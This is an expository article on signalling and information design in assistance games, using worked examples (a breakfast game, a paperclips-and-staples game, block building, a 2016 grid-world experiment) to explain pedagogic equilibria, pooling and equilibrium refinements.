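# Signalling and information design when a human moves first and a robot best-responds

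## What game do the human and the robot play?

In a signalling game, one of two players knows something the other does not and moves first. The second player sees that move, works out what it suggests about the hidden fact, and makes a choice that affects them both. A job applicant with a degree and an employer setting a wage are playing such a game.

An assistance game has two players, a person and a robot whose job is to serve her. She knows what she wants. The robot has only a rough idea, but its payoff is the same as hers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed this game as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people actually want. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, a program watches someone act and infers her goal, assuming that she acts as if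 nobody were watching. In an assistance game, she knows that the robot is watching, so she may choose an action partly for its direct effect and partly for what the robot will learn from it.

Information design is a related theory in which a sender commits to a rule for sending signals before having any information to signal. It shares most of its mathematics with signalling games, and the two are easy to confuse.

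### One round, step by step

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, describe a round that they then repeat many times. Played once, and with a known probability for each thing the human might want, it goes like this:

1. Nature, the game theorist's name for chance, draws a hidden value θ from a set Θ. Both players know the probability p(θ) of each draw. These probabilities are the prior.
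2. The human sees θ and takes an action h.
3. The robot sees h but not θ, and takes an action r.
4. Both receive the same payoff, u(h, r; θ).

The hidden value θ is the part of the human's preferences that she knows and the robot does not. Game theorists call it her type, so the same person is one type when she wants coffee and another when she wants tea.

The 2016 definition is broader than this human-first round. The human and robot act simultaneously in each of many time steps, see each other's actions, and collect rewards as the state of the world changes. The human-first round is the smallest case of a variant that Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors call apprenticeship, which has a learning phase followed by a deployment phase in which the robot acts alone. In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples, taking one action each.

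Two of the game's assumptions are strong. The first is that the human knows θ. Hadfield-Menell called this "wrong but perhaps useful" in a 2021 interview on the AI-safety podcast AXRP, and pointed to later work in which the person learns what she likes by trying things. The second is that the robot has no aims of its own. In economists' large literature on principals and agents, such as employers and employees, problems arise because the agent has desires too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead attribute the whole problem to the robot's ignorance: if anyone could write down the right reward function, engineers could program it in. This assumes that engineers can build a machine that actually pursues θ, whatever θ is.

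### Strategies, beliefs and best responses

An invented game illustrates the definitions. A human wants coffee with probability 0.7 and tea with probability 0.3. She can fill the kettle, grind coffee beans or warm the teapot, and the robot then brews one of the two drinks. The right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. A full kettle is worth 2 to her whichever drink she wants. Ground beans are worth 1 if she wants coffee, a warm teapot is worth 1 if she wants tea, and each is worth nothing otherwise.

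A strategy is a complete plan. The human's strategy names an action for each θ, which gives her 3 × 3 = 9 plans. The robot's strategy names a drink for each action it might see, including actions the human never takes, which gives it 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. (Either player may also randomise.)

Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the robot's probabilities after it has seen the action. Write q(h | θ) for the probability that a human with hidden value θ takes action h under her strategy. Then

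p(θ | h) = p(θ) q(h | θ) / Σ p(θ′) q(h | θ′),

where the sum runs over every θ′ in Θ. Suppose that coffee drinkers always fill the kettle and tea drinkers fill it half the time. After seeing a full kettle, the robot's probability for coffee is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or about 0.82.

A best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff, given one's beliefs and the other player's strategy. If the robot assigns probability 0.82 to the human wanting coffee, it expects 8.2 from brewing coffee and 1.8 from brewing tea, so it brews coffee. The human's best response depends on their type. If the robot answers a full kettle with coffee and a warm teapot with tea, a tea drinker gets 2 from the kettle and 1 + 10 = 11 from the teapot, and so prefers the teapot.

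The standard solution for such games is the perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, spell out its requirements with a human as sender and a robot as receiver:

- After every possible action, the robot has some belief about θ.
- The robot's reply to each action is a best response given that belief.
- Each type of human takes the action that is best for her, given how the robot will reply.
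- After any action that some type takes, the robot's belief follows from Bayes' rule and the human's strategy.

If no type ever grinds beans, the last requirement doesn't determine what the robot would believe on seeing the human grind them, because the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero. This is called an off-path belief, and the definition leaves it almost unconstrained. Whether an equilibrium exists can depend on which off-path belief the robot holds.

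In a *separating* equilibrium, each type takes a different action. Coffee drinkers fill the kettle and tea drinkers warm the teapot, so the robot always brews the right drink. The average payoff is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 11 = 11.7.

In a *pooling* equilibrium, all types act alike. Everyone fills the kettle, the robot learns nothing and brews coffee, and the average payoff is 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 9. The robot's off-path belief, its belief after an action no one takes, can sustain this equilibrium even though the two players have the same interests. If the robot would assume that someone who warms the teapot wants coffee, a tea drinker who warms it gets 1 instead of 2, so she doesn't. If the robot would instead take a warm teapot as a sign of tea, she would warm it, and pooling would no longer be an equilibrium.

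A *partition* equilibrium arises when θ is a number on a scale and ranges of types share an action. For example, a human who wants anywhere from 0 to 600 millilitres of coffee sets out a small, medium or large cup, and the robot learns only which third of the scale she is in. The idea comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), which showed that equilibrium messages between a better-informed sender and a receiver always take this form under standard assumptions. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, each such game has a whole number N, and an equilibrium with p ranges exists for every p up to N. The theorem holds, though its original proof contained errors, which *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repaired.

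### Shared payoffs and useful signals

In the textbook signalling game, each player has their own payoff, which may depend on the hidden fact and on both players' actions. An assistance game is the special case in which the two payoffs are equal. This removes the problem that most of the early literature studied, which was how a receiver can trust a sender who wants to mislead him.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how elaborate a model that problem needs. Suppose half of all applicants produce 1 for an employer and the other half produce 2. Education doesn't change what they produce, but y units of it cost the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. For any y* between 1 and 2, only the more productive group studies. At y* = 1.5, a less productive applicant would net 0.5 by studying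 and 1 by not studying, while a more productive one nets 1.25 by studying. Without education as a signal, everyone would have earned 1.5, so in this case even the more productive applicants are worse off. The groups separate only because education costs more for the less productive applicants, who would otherwise imitate the more productive ones.

In the breakfast game, the human has no incentive to mislead the robot about her preferences. If the robot mistakes a tea drinker for a coffee drinker, she gets the wrong drink. Whatever action she has taken, she most wants the robot to respond as it would if it knew θ. A signal can therefore be informative here even if it is no harder to send falsely than truthfully.

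Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe the "dual role" of actions, which both earn reward and signal the hidden state. These roles can conflict. In the separating equilibrium, the tea drinker warms the teapot, worth 1 to her, instead of filling the kettle, worth 2, so that the robot can infer what to brew. She loses 1 but gains 10 when it brews tea. If the full kettle had been worth 12 to her, she would have filled it and accepted coffee, even though both players would have preferred the robot to know she wanted tea.

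This distinguishes the game from cheap talk, in which messages affect payoffs only through the receiver's reply. If the human could type her preferences without giving up any reward, the tension would disappear, at least in theory. On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan pointed out that in one equilibrium of such a game, the human writes down her whole reward function and then does nothing more. Hadfield-Menell agreed that such a code can carry a great deal of information. But he called it incredibly brittle, because if the human encodes her wishes one way and the robot decodes them another, nothing limits how badly the robot may do.

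### Acting first is not committing first

The human moves first, but she is not a Stackelberg leader, meaning a player who commits to a whole strategy before the other player chooses one. She already knows θ when she acts, and she does what is best for her at that point. A human leader would commit to a plan for every θ before learning θ, and the robot would know the plan.

The difference can be large when interests conflict. *Signaling with Commitment* (Boleslavsky and Shadmehr, 2023) describes an organisation that handles grievances. Dismissing a grievance is worth 1 to it and providing a remedy is worth 0. Outsiders see only the decision, and they punish a dismissal if they think the grievance was probably valid. Suppose punishment reduces the organisation's payoff by 0.8, 60% of grievances are valid, and outsiders don't punish if they think a dismissed grievance is at least 50% likely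 to have been invalid. An organisation that decides case by case dismisses everything, because even a punished dismissal is worth 0.2, which is more than a remedy. Only 40% of dismissed grievances are then invalid, so outsiders punish and the organisation gets 0.2. If it instead commits in advance to remedying one in three valid grievances, dismissed cases are evenly split between valid and invalid, outsiders don't punish, and its average payoff rises to 0.8. The commitment must be binding, because the organisation would rather dismiss each valid grievance when it comes up.

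When the human and the robot share a payoff, the best plan does not require the human to commit to it. The pair of strategies with the highest average payoff is already an equilibrium, because if the human could gain by departing from it for some θ, the robot's payoff would rise by the same amount and the pair would not have been the best. A leader can do no better than this pair. As Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note, in games of common interest the optimal equilibrium is also each player's Stackelberg equilibrium.

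Commitment still determines which equilibrium the two play. The breakfast game has a second separating equilibrium, in which coffee drinkers grind beans and a full kettle means tea. It averages 11.3, nearly as good as the first. But if the human follows the first code while the robot follows the second, every coffee drinker gets tea. Even if the robot still reads a warm teapot correctly, the average drops to 4.7, well below the 9 they would get with no communication. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their optimal pair is the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ, and they leave the coordination problem to later work.

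The robot can also be the leader. In Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, the machine commits to a policy at the start of each episode, such as which doors it will unlock in a maze. The human, who alone knows where she wants to go, then responds to that policy. The situation is similar when a manufacturer publishes the rule a household robot uses to interpret its owner's actions, even though the robot still acts after its owner.

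### Where the model comes from

The philosopher David Lewis described an earlier, cooperative version of this game in *Convention* (1969). The sender sees the state of the world, the receiver sees only the signal, and both want the receiver to take the action that suits the state. Any code works if both use it, which is how Lewis explained that signals can have meaning by convention. In Spence's model, four years later, the applicants' interests differed from the receiver's and their signal was costly. Crawford and Sobel kept the differing interests but made the signal free to send.

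*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) changed the timing so that the sender chooses how to reveal the hidden fact without yet knowing it. For example, a prosecutor can shape what a judge learns by choosing which tests and witnesses an investigation will include, but the law then obliges him to report the full result truthfully. In the assistance game, the players share interests, as they do in Lewis's game, but their actions are also worth something in themselves.

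| Model | Interests | Cost of the signal | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Identical | None | None; the players need a common code |
| Spence | Every applicant wants the high wage, deserved or not | Positive, and lower for the more productive | None |
| Sobel and Crawford | May differ | None | None |
| Kamenica and Gentzkow | May differ | None | The sender fixes the rule before anyone knows the facts |
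| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Identical | Whatever useful work the human gives up in order to inform | Not needed to sustain the best pair, though the players must agree on it |

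## How does the human's first move change the robot's beliefs?

In the breakfast game the human could want only two things, so a single action could reveal which one. Usually there are more possible preferences than actions, so the robot learns only roughly what the human wants. The office-supplies example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is one such case, and it is small enough to solve by hand.

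A human needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot doesn't know. So p paperclips and s staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)s. If θ = 0.9, she values a paperclip nine times as much as a staple, and if θ = 0.5, she values the two equally. The robot starts with a uniform prior, considering every value of θ equally likely.

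The human acts first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees what she made, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Both players receive the value of all the items made.

The robot can make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of either one. Fifty of each are worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 paperclips are worth 90θ and 90 staples are worth 90(1 − θ). A robot that knew θ would therefore make paperclips if θ was above 5/9 (about 0.556), staples if it was below 4/9 (about 0.444), and 50 of each in between. The human makes two items whether or not she mixes. Two paperclips are worth 2θ, two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), and one of each is worth 1, which is never more than the better of the other two. So the robot needs to know whether θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, but a human who considers only the value of her own items has no reason to show it.

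### The robot responds to an expert

A human who gives an expert demonstration, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes, works as if the robot weren't there. She makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. At exactly 0.5, all three options are worth 1, and by convention she makes one of each.

Bayes' rule is easy to apply here because each type takes one action for certain. The robot rules out every θ that would have led to a different action, and the remaining values stay equally likely. After the human makes two paperclips, θ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, with a mean of 0.75.

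Because payoffs are linear in θ, the robot needs only the mean of its posterior to choose an action. The expected value of 90 paperclips, for example, is 90 times the mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that in every game where the human first demonstrates and the robot then acts alone, the robot should do whatever would be best if θ were equal to its mean. With a mean of 0.75, the robot expects 67.5 from 90 paperclips, 50 from 50 of each and 22.5 from 90 staples, so it makes paperclips. After the human makes two staples, the mean is 0.25, and by the same arithmetic the robot makes staples.

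These beliefs depend on the human's whole strategy as well as on the action the robot sees. In another example from the 2016 paper, the human makes two staples only if θ is below 1/3, one of each if it is in the middle third, and two paperclips otherwise. When the robot sees two staples, its mean for θ is then 1/6 instead of 1/4, because a human with θ of 1/3 or more would have made something else.

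One of each is a special case. An expert makes it only when θ is exactly 0.5, which has probability zero under a uniform prior, so the robot's belief is as open as an off-path belief. The obvious belief is that θ is 0.5. Fifty of each are then worth 50 and 90 of either item only 45, so the robot mixes. It would do the same if it dismissed the action as a slip and kept its prior, since the mean of the prior is also 0.5. (Some other beliefs would lead it to specialise, and these can support rival equilibria.)

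### The human responds to the robot

If the human knows how the robot will respond, she is choosing between totals of 92 paperclips, 92 staples, or 51 of each, rather than between piles of two items. Hadfield-Menell (2021) writes out these totals in a proof in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*.

These are worth 92θ, 51 and 92(1 − θ). One of each is her best action when 51 is at least as large as both of the others, which gives

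41/92 ≤ θ ≤ 51/92,

or roughly 0.446 to 0.554. An expert would have made one of each only at a single point. Now almost 11% of the possible types do.

A human with θ = 0.52 likes paperclips slightly more than staples. If she acts as an expert, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. The robot concludes that she probably likes paperclips a lot and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 1, so she loses 0.04. But the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips, so she is better off by 3.16 overall.

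A human with θ = 0.555 would also rather have 50 of each from the robot, because 90 paperclips are worth only 49.95 to her. But to get 50 of each, she would have to make one of each herself, which would lose her 0.11 on her own work and gain her only 0.05 on the robot's. So she makes two paperclips and accepts 90 more. The loss exceeds the gain for every θ between 51/92 and 5/9, which is why the human switches to paperclips at 51/92, slightly below the 5/9 at which a fully informed robot would switch.

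The robot must now reconsider too, because it had been responding to an expert and the human no longer acts like one. Its best responses stay the same even though its beliefs change. If she makes two paperclips, θ must be above 51/92, so its mean is now about 0.777, and 90 paperclips are worth 69.9, against 50 for the mixture. If she makes one of each, θ is in the middle band, its mean is 0.5, and mixing still beats specialising by 50 to 45.

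| Human makes | θ if she is an expert | Mean | θ if she responds to the robot | Mean | Robot's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.554 to 1 | 0.777 | 90 paperclips |
| One of each | 0.5 exactly | 0.5 | 0.446 to 0.554 | 0.5 | 50 of each |
| Two staples | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.446 | 0.223 | 90 staples |

The robot has no reason to change its responses, so the human has no reason to change hers, and the process stops. The result is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium that partitions θ into three ranges. Hadfield-Menell calls a pair of strategies that are mutual best responses in an assistance game a "pedagogic equilibrium".

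In the equilibrium, the human makes one of each with a probability of almost 11%, and Bayes' rule applies to that action in the ordinary way. An expert would almost never make one of each, but here the human does it to signal that the robot should make some of both.

### How much she gains by teaching

If the robot ignored the human, it would make 50 of each every time, and the average payoff with an expert human would be 51.5. If the robot learns from the expert's action, the average rises to 69. If the human also takes the robot's learning into account, the average is about 69.27.

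In this game, nearly all of the benefit comes from the robot learning from the human's ordinary work, and deliberate teaching adds about 0.4%. The gain is small because only types with θ near 0.5 change their actions. Those types gain 2.5 on average, and almost 5 if θ is very close to 0.5. No type loses, because the robot responds to each action as it did before.

Teaching the robot can still be worthwhile when the human's own output is comparable to the robot's. In the original example, she gives up only a small part of two items to redirect a machine that makes 90. Suppose instead that she could also make 90 of one item, or 45 of each. She would then compare 180 paperclips with 95 of each item, and would still choose the mixture for θ between about 0.472 and 0.528. This band is half as wide as before because she gives up more of her own output by teaching.

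The robot's bonus for mixing matters much more. If the robot could make only 45 of each instead of 50, the human would compare 92θ and 92(1 − θ) with 46. Making one of each would never be strictly better for her, so she could act as an expert without losing anything.

### Expert demonstration need not be a best response

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the example into a theorem. Write π^E for the expert's strategy and br(π) for a best response to π. Then br(π^E) is a robot that learns from an expert, and br(br(π^E)) is the human's best response to that robot. The theorem says that there are games in which

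br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E.

The calculation above proves the theorem, which claims only that such games exist, so one counterexample is enough. In other games, such as the version with 45 of each, expert demonstration is a good response. The human has reason to depart from it when another action would change the robot's choice and the improvement would be worth more to her than the work she gives up.

The theorem matters for engineers who build robots that learn by watching people. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person demonstrating a task is an expert performing it as well as possible, but someone who understands how the robot learns has reason to depart from this to help the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly rather than ones that earn the most reward. They add that wrong assumptions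 about users are notorious for exposing bugs in software.

In the office-supplies game, the wrong assumption happens to be harmless. If the robot still believes it is watching an expert and sees the human make one of each item, it will be certain that θ is exactly 0.5, though the true value may be 0.45 or 0.55. This error doesn't affect the robot's choice between making 90 of one item or 50 of each. But if the robot carried its certainty over to a later job with finer choices, it could pick the wrong one and have no reason to check.

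### When the human can't correct the robot by herself

A robot that treats every action as an expert demonstration is sometimes called a literal robot. The human in the office-supplies game can steer such a robot because one of her actions gets the response she wants, but a human doesn't always have such an action. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Partway through, the first shape needs the next block at the side, while the second can take it at the side or on top, since the other position will get its block a turn later.

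The robot assumes that the human is an expert who chooses at random between equally good moves. A block at the side then has probability 1 if she wants the first shape and 1/2 if she wants the second. If the robot's prior for the first shape is b, its posterior after seeing a block at the side is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If the robot's prior for the first shape is 0.25, its posterior after the human's move is 0.4. The robot still thinks the second shape is more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong structure. If the human had put her block on top, the robot would have put the last one at the side, with the same result. Whenever the prior for the first shape is below 1/3, no move by the human will get it built.

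Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. It arises because the moves that are best for one goal are also among the best for another. The formula already assumes that the human never makes a mistake, so the limit doesn't come from doubts about her competence.

To remove the ceiling, the robot has to change how it interprets her move. A human who wants the second shape can place the block at the side or the top equally well. If she always chooses the top, she loses nothing, and a block at the side can only mean that she wants the first shape. A robot that expects her to do this will build whichever shape she wants, whatever its prior, as long as that prior gave each shape some chance.

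This takes the same four steps as the office-supplies game: an expert human, a robot that responds to her, a human who responds to that robot, and a robot that responds to that human. The fourth step changed only the robot's beliefs in that game, but with the blocks it also changes the robot's actions. Without it, a human who wants the first shape may have no way to get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the four steps reach an optimal equilibrium in a class of games that they call action-separable, in which one well-chosen action can resolve the robot's uncertainty. Outside such a class, there is no general reason to expect the process to end in four steps.

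### The grid-world experiment of 2016

Both games are small enough for the human to compare all her options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested whether teaching helps in a larger problem, where an exact best response takes too much computation to find. They used a simulation in which a program played the human.

The game takes place on a map divided into squares, each with its own reward. In the first half, the human steers the robot by remote control, starting from the middle of the map, while the robot records the path. In the second half, the robot starts on a random square and moves by itself.

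A few fixed points on the map each add a reward or penalty that fades with distance. The list of weights θ determines how large each contribution is and whether it is a reward or a penalty. The robot knows where the points are but not the weights, which the experimenters drew at random between −1 and 1.

The robot learned the weights with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that assumes the human usually takes high-reward paths but sometimes takes worse ones. The method looks for weights under which her expected time near each point is about the same as the time she actually spent there.

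The experiment compared two ways of demonstrating. The expert collected as much reward as possible. The instructive human chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) measures how much time the path spends near each point, so the first term is the reward it collects. φ_θ is the average pattern of visits the robot would expect from someone with her true weights. The second term penalises paths that differ from this pattern, and η sets how much reward she will give up to match it. Ideally she would calculate how well the robot would perform after seeing each possible path, but that would take too long, so she uses this formula as a shortcut.

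One map in the paper has two areas of high reward and shows why the two demonstrations differ. The expert goes straight to the better area and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where the maximum is. The instructive human visits both areas, and the robot's estimate of the rewards ends up much closer to the truth.

The researchers ran the comparison with 3 points and with 10, using 500 random sets of weights and giving both demonstrators the same sets. Their main measure was regret, the difference between what the robot could have earned if it had known θ and what it earned with the weights it inferred. They also measured how far the inferred rewards were from the true ones, and how far the paths predicted by the inferred weights were from those predicted by the true weights (the KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions). The 2021 dissertation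 gives the averages, and lower is better throughout:

| Measure | 3 points, expert | 3 points, instructive | 10 points, expert | 10 points, instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstration did better on every measure, and the differences were very unlikely to be chance (F > 962 and p < .0001 for each). It reduced regret by 98% with 3 points and by about 73% with 10, even though with 10 the inferred rewards were still almost as far from the true ones as after an expert demonstration. Apparently the robot can act fairly well even when it is wrong about many details of the human's preferences, as long as it is right about the details that affect its choices.

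A follow-up varied how rational the robot expected the human to be and found that regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what it sees. If it expects perfect behaviour, the human can't show it which weights are hers, because many different weights have the same best path. The office-supplies robot likewise can't tell 0.52 from 0.95 when it sees two paperclips.

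These results are good evidence that the shortcut works, but they probably overstate the benefit of teaching slightly. None of the three measures subtracts the reward the human gives up while demonstrating, even though that reward counts in an assistance game. The robot's learning method also stayed fixed, so the experiment tested the human's response to a literal robot, not an equilibrium between the two.

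The simulated human could also calculate exactly what the robot would expect to see, which a real person couldn't do. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, cautions that with more complicated robots, people may find it easier to perform a task nearly as well as they can than to teach it optimally, because teaching also requires them to think about how the robot learns. Even with paperclips and staples, a person would have to work out that the robot takes two paperclips as a request for 90 more. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a "very preliminary" test with real people, who had two steps to show a virtual robot which recipe they were making and finish it together.

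## Which equilibria does the game have, and how good are they?

In the office-supplies game, a short chain of best responses starting from an expert demonstration led to an equilibrium that averages about 69.27. No equilibrium of this game does better. The game has many other equilibria, most of them nearly as good and at least one much worse, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one a human and a robot will play.

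### The best joint strategy is an equilibrium

When players share a payoff, their best joint strategy is always an equilibrium. This result comes from team theory, the branch of economics that studies groups with a common goal. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) call it obvious and credit it to Marschak and Radner (1972). The proof is short and also handles off-path beliefs.

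Write π_H for the human's plan and π_R for the robot's. Their average payoff is

U(π_H, π_R) = Σ p(θ) u(π_H(θ), π_R(π_H(θ)); θ),

where the sum runs over every θ in Θ. If there are finitely many plans, some pair has the highest U. (Randomising can't beat it, as *On the NP-completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy* points out, because the payoff of a randomised strategy is an average of the payoffs of deterministic ones.) Now check that pair against the requirements for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium:

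- Suppose some type of human would gain by a different action, or the robot by a different reply to an action that some type takes. That change alone would raise U, which is already as high as it can be.
- After an action that no type takes, the robot can hold any belief and give any reply that is best under it, since U doesn't depend on that reply. If the reply tempted some type to take the action, then that reply and her switch together would give a higher U, which is again impossible.

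So the best pair doesn't depend on any particular off-path belief. A best pair also exists in the office-supplies game, even though θ can take infinitely many values, because the robot has only 27 plans and the human has a best response to each.

*Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (McLennan, 1998) uses the same property to study elections. Under Condorcet's theorem, a group of voters who want the same outcome but have different information decides better on average than any one member would. Simple versions of the theorem assume that people vote sincerely. McLennan showed that versions with strategic voters follow automatically, because the voters' best joint strategy does at least as well as sincere voting. The same argument applies to robots. An expert demonstration followed by a literal robot's reply averages 69, so we know without solving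 the game that some equilibrium averages at least 69.

The converse of the theorem is false. An equilibrium may not be optimal, because it only requires that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Emmons and colleagues give an example with two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of people, one going home and the other going to work. The taxis earn 2 if they split up and 1 if they both go to the same group. If each tosses a coin to choose a group, they average 1.5. This is an equilibrium because each taxi is equally likely to go to either group, so the other can't raise the average by changing its own choice.

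### Six ways to use three actions

In the office-supplies game, the human has three actions and the robot has three replies. There are six ways to match actions with replies one to one, and each is an equilibrium.

In the best equilibrium, which might be called the natural code, the robot responds to two paperclips by making 90 more paperclips, to two staples by making 90 more staples, and to one of each by making 50 more of each. The inverted code swaps the first two responses, so a human who wants paperclips makes two staples and ends up with 90 paperclips and 2 staples. Under the inverted code, she makes one of each when θ is between 39/88 and 49/88 (about 0.443 to 0.557).

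Neither player can gain by abandoning the inverted code alone. If a human who loves paperclips made two of them, the robot would make 90 staples. If the robot responded to two staples by making more staples, it would make them for people who want paperclips. The code averages 68.28, only about 1 less than the natural code, because the robot still makes the right thing for almost everyone and the human loses at most 2 on her own items.

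The other four codes fall in between. Two of them swap the meaning of "one of each" with that of "two paperclips" or "two staples", and average 69.03. The other two rotate all three meanings and average 68.53.

Expert demonstration can also be an equilibrium, if the robot has a suitable off-path belief. For example, if the human made one of each item, the robot might infer that she wants paperclips and make 90 of them. She would then get 91 paperclips and 1 staple, which is never better for her than making two of the item she prefers. She therefore acts as an expert, and her average payoff is 69.00. The average is the same with a literal robot, but expert demonstration is not her best response to it.

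| Strategies | Average payoff | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot knows θ from the start (oracle value) | 69.28 | A benchmark, not available to the players |
| Natural code | 69.27 | Yes |
| One of each swaps meanings with two of one item | 69.03 | Yes |
| Expert demonstration, literal robot | 69.00 | No |
| Expert demonstration, robot takes one of each as a request for paperclips | 69.00 | Yes |
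| All three meanings rotate | 68.53 | Yes |
| Inverted code | 68.28 | Yes |
| Robot always makes 50 of each | 51.50 | No |
| Everyone makes one of each | 51.00 | Yes |
| Human uses the natural code, robot the inverted one | 24.80 | No |

Under the uniform prior, the best equilibrium is only about 0.006 below the oracle value. The robot's ignorance lowers the value so little because the robot has only three useful replies and the human has three actions with which to ask for them. Choosing a poor code lowers the value by about 1, and having no code lowers it by about 18. The outcome is by far the worst when the human and the robot use different codes.

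### When ignoring the human is an equilibrium

Every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium in which nobody communicates, which economists call babbling. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender gains nothing by choosing one over another, so she may as well send the same one whatever she knows. The messages then carry no information, and the receiver is right to ignore them.

This argument can fail when the human's action is worth something in itself. Suppose the robot ignores her and always makes 50 of each. She can no longer influence it, so she works as an expert would, and her work reveals her values. A robot that sees her make two paperclips does best to make 90 more, so ignoring her isn't a best response. Nor is always making 90 of one item, for the same reason.

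In the breakfast game, the robot ignoring the human is an equilibrium, because coffee drinkers and tea drinkers both fill the kettle when their action can't affect the drink. So ignoring her fails to be an equilibrium only if different types, when ignored, would act differently enough to change the robot's best reply.

### What holds up the pooling equilibrium

The office-supplies game has equilibria in which the robot learns nothing. In one, every human makes one of each item, the robot keeps its prior and makes 50 of each, and everyone gets 51. This is slightly worse than if the robot ignored whatever the human made, because she would then make the items she prefers.

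To keep her from doing that, the robot must threaten to respond badly to two paperclips, and the threat has to be surprisingly precise. None of its three replies works on its own:

- If it makes 90 paperclips, anyone with θ above 51/92 gains by making two paperclips.
- If it makes 50 of each, anyone with θ above 0.5 gains.
- If it makes 90 staples, anyone with θ below 39/88 gains, because people who love staples would happily make two paperclips to get them.

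The robot therefore has to randomise, which it is willing to do only if two replies are equally good and the third is no better. The only such mixture that deters everybody is between 50 of each and 90 staples, which are equally good when the mean of θ is 4/9. So on seeing two paperclips, the robot must conclude that the human slightly prefers staples.

Let q be the probability that it makes 90 staples. A human who makes two paperclips then expects

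2θ + 50(1 − q) + 90q(1 − θ).

This must be at most 51 for every θ. The expression is linear in θ, so we only need to check the two ends. The condition gives q ≥ 0.02 at θ = 1 and q ≤ 0.025 at θ = 0, so the robot must make 90 staples between 2% and 2.5% of the time. By symmetry, the same range applies to how often it responds to two staples with 90 paperclips.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows such a robot, but it is hard to imagine anyone building one. The robot has to read an action as mild evidence for the opposite of its obvious meaning, then randomise within a narrow range even though it has no reason to prefer that range to any other.

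### The standard refinements don't remove it

Game theorists have proposed many conditions, called refinements, to discard equilibria that depend on implausible off-path beliefs. The best known is the intuitive criterion, which Cho and Kreps introduced in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). *Lecture 3* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT slides on signalling games, defines it in two steps. For each action that no type takes in equilibrium, the first step excludes every type who would do worse by taking it than in equilibrium, no matter which reply the receiver chose from those that are best under some belief. The second step assumes the receiver knows that the sender is one of the remaining types. The equilibrium fails if one of those types would then be sure to gain from the action.

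The criterion works well on the breakfast game, where it rules out the pooling equilibrium in which everyone fills the kettle and gets coffee. A coffee drinker gets 12 in that equilibrium. She could get at most 10 by warming the teapot, because the right drink is worth 10 to her and a warm teapot is worth nothing. A tea drinker gets 2 and could get 11 by warming the teapot. Only a tea drinker could gain from warming it, so a robot that sees a warm teapot should brew tea. The tea drinker would then warm the teapot instead of filling the kettle, so pooling would no longer be an equilibrium.

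In the office-supplies game, pooling on one of each passes the criterion, which excludes only types with θ between about 0.443 and 0.5. A human with a higher θ could gain by making two paperclips if, for example, the robot then made 50 of each, and a human with a lower θ could gain if it made 90 staples. The robot can still believe that someone who made two paperclips loves staples, loves paperclips, or is equally likely to love either, so no remaining type can be sure of gaining. The robot can also still hold a belief with a mean of 4/9.

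The intuitive criterion rejects the equilibrium in which humans act as experts and the robot interprets one of each as a request for paperclips. Only humans with θ between about 0.446 and 0.554 could gain by making one of each. If the robot knows this, it responds by making 50 of each, and those humans do gain. The rejected equilibrium is worth 69, which is more than the 51 from an equilibrium that the criterion accepts.

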